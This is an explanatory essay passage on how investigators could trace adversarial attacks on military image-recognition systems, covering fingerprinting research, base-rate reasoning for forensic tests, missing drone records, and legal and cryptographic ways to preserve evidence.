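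DARPA's Reverse Engineering of Deceptions programme looked for ways to recover the tools behind falsified media and adversarial inputs. Nicholson and Emanuele (2023) tested a version of this idea in *Reverse Engineering Adversarial Attacks with Fingerprints from Adversarial Examples*. They used five digital attacks, four of them with four perturbation budgets each, which made 17 combinations. A network given only the changes to each image identified the right combination 99.4 percent of the time.

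An investigator normally has only the altered image. The researchers therefore estimated the changes by comparing each image with a JPEG-compressed copy, since compression removes some of the fine detail. Accuracy fell to about 85 percent, far above the 6 percent expected from guessing. But the network had been trained on all the attacks it was tested on, and nobody had printed or photographed the images. Identifying the method would reveal little about who used it, because anyone can download the common attacks.

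In *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022) instead tried to reconstruct the unaltered picture. They trained a network to remove the adversarial change so that the classifier gave the same output as for the original. An investigator could use such a reconstruction to estimate how the model would have classified the picture without interference. The method is less useful for a painted roof, because the camera recorded a real pattern and no unaltered picture existed.

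How much weight a forensic test deserves depends on how common deception is. Let q be the share of errors that crafted patterns cause, h the share of crafted patterns that the test recognises, and f the share of ordinary errors that it wrongly flags. The chance that a flagged case really involves a crafted pattern is

q × h ÷ [q × h + (1 − q) × f]

A test might detect 95 percent of the misidentifications caused by crafted patterns and wrongly flag 2 percent of the others. A positive result would then mean a 4.5 percent chance of deception if crafted patterns cause one in 1,000 misidentifications, and a 92 percent chance if they cause one in five. Nobody has a reliable figure for that share in war, so an investigator should not treat a positive result as proof without physical or documentary evidence.

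### What missing records let each side claim

A drone that flies into its target destroys any recording it carries. Ten minutes of uncompressed colour video, at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and ten frames a second, takes about 37 gigabytes, which a small drone could store but might have trouble transmitting from the front. One frame takes only about 6 megabytes. Sending the last few frames with their labels would preserve much of the evidence, unless enemy jamming blocked the link.

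The adversary can also destroy evidence, for instance by repainting the bus or removing what is left of its roof, and each gap in the record leaves two explanations possible.

| What is missing | What the deployer can claim | What the adversary can claim |
|---|---|---|
| The original images | A pattern on the roof deceived the detector | The bus was plain and the detector failed |
| The model version | The model had passed its tests, so somebody must have deceived it | The model was faulty and the deployer has since replaced it |
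| The operator's screen and actions | The operator saw a convincing tank | The operator saw passengers and fired anyway |
| Logs of earlier errors | Nobody could have expected this | The deployer knew of the weakness and ignored it |

Such disputes can persist even when no adversarial pattern is suspected, as after the strike on a school in Minab. *Tehran accuses US of 'calculated' assault on school* reports that Iran called the strike deliberate. The preliminary US finding described a targeting mistake. In July, President Trump told Fox News that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. The Pentagon has not released its targeting records, which could settle much of the disagreement.

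Courts can discourage parties from withholding evidence by drawing conclusions against those that do, and the EU's new liability directive requires courts to do this with manufacturers. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, about British warships that struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice allowed a state to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence when another state's exclusive control of its territory prevented direct proof. Lawyers could argue that the same should apply when one party has exclusive control of a weapon's logs, though the court was addressing control of territory. The argument would not help against a deployer if an enemy had destroyed its logs.

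Armed forces could keep a detector's weights and images secret but give an outside body a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file changes. In a dispute, a court could examine the files in private and check them against the hashes. This would show whether anyone had altered the files, but not whether the armed forces had left some out from the start.
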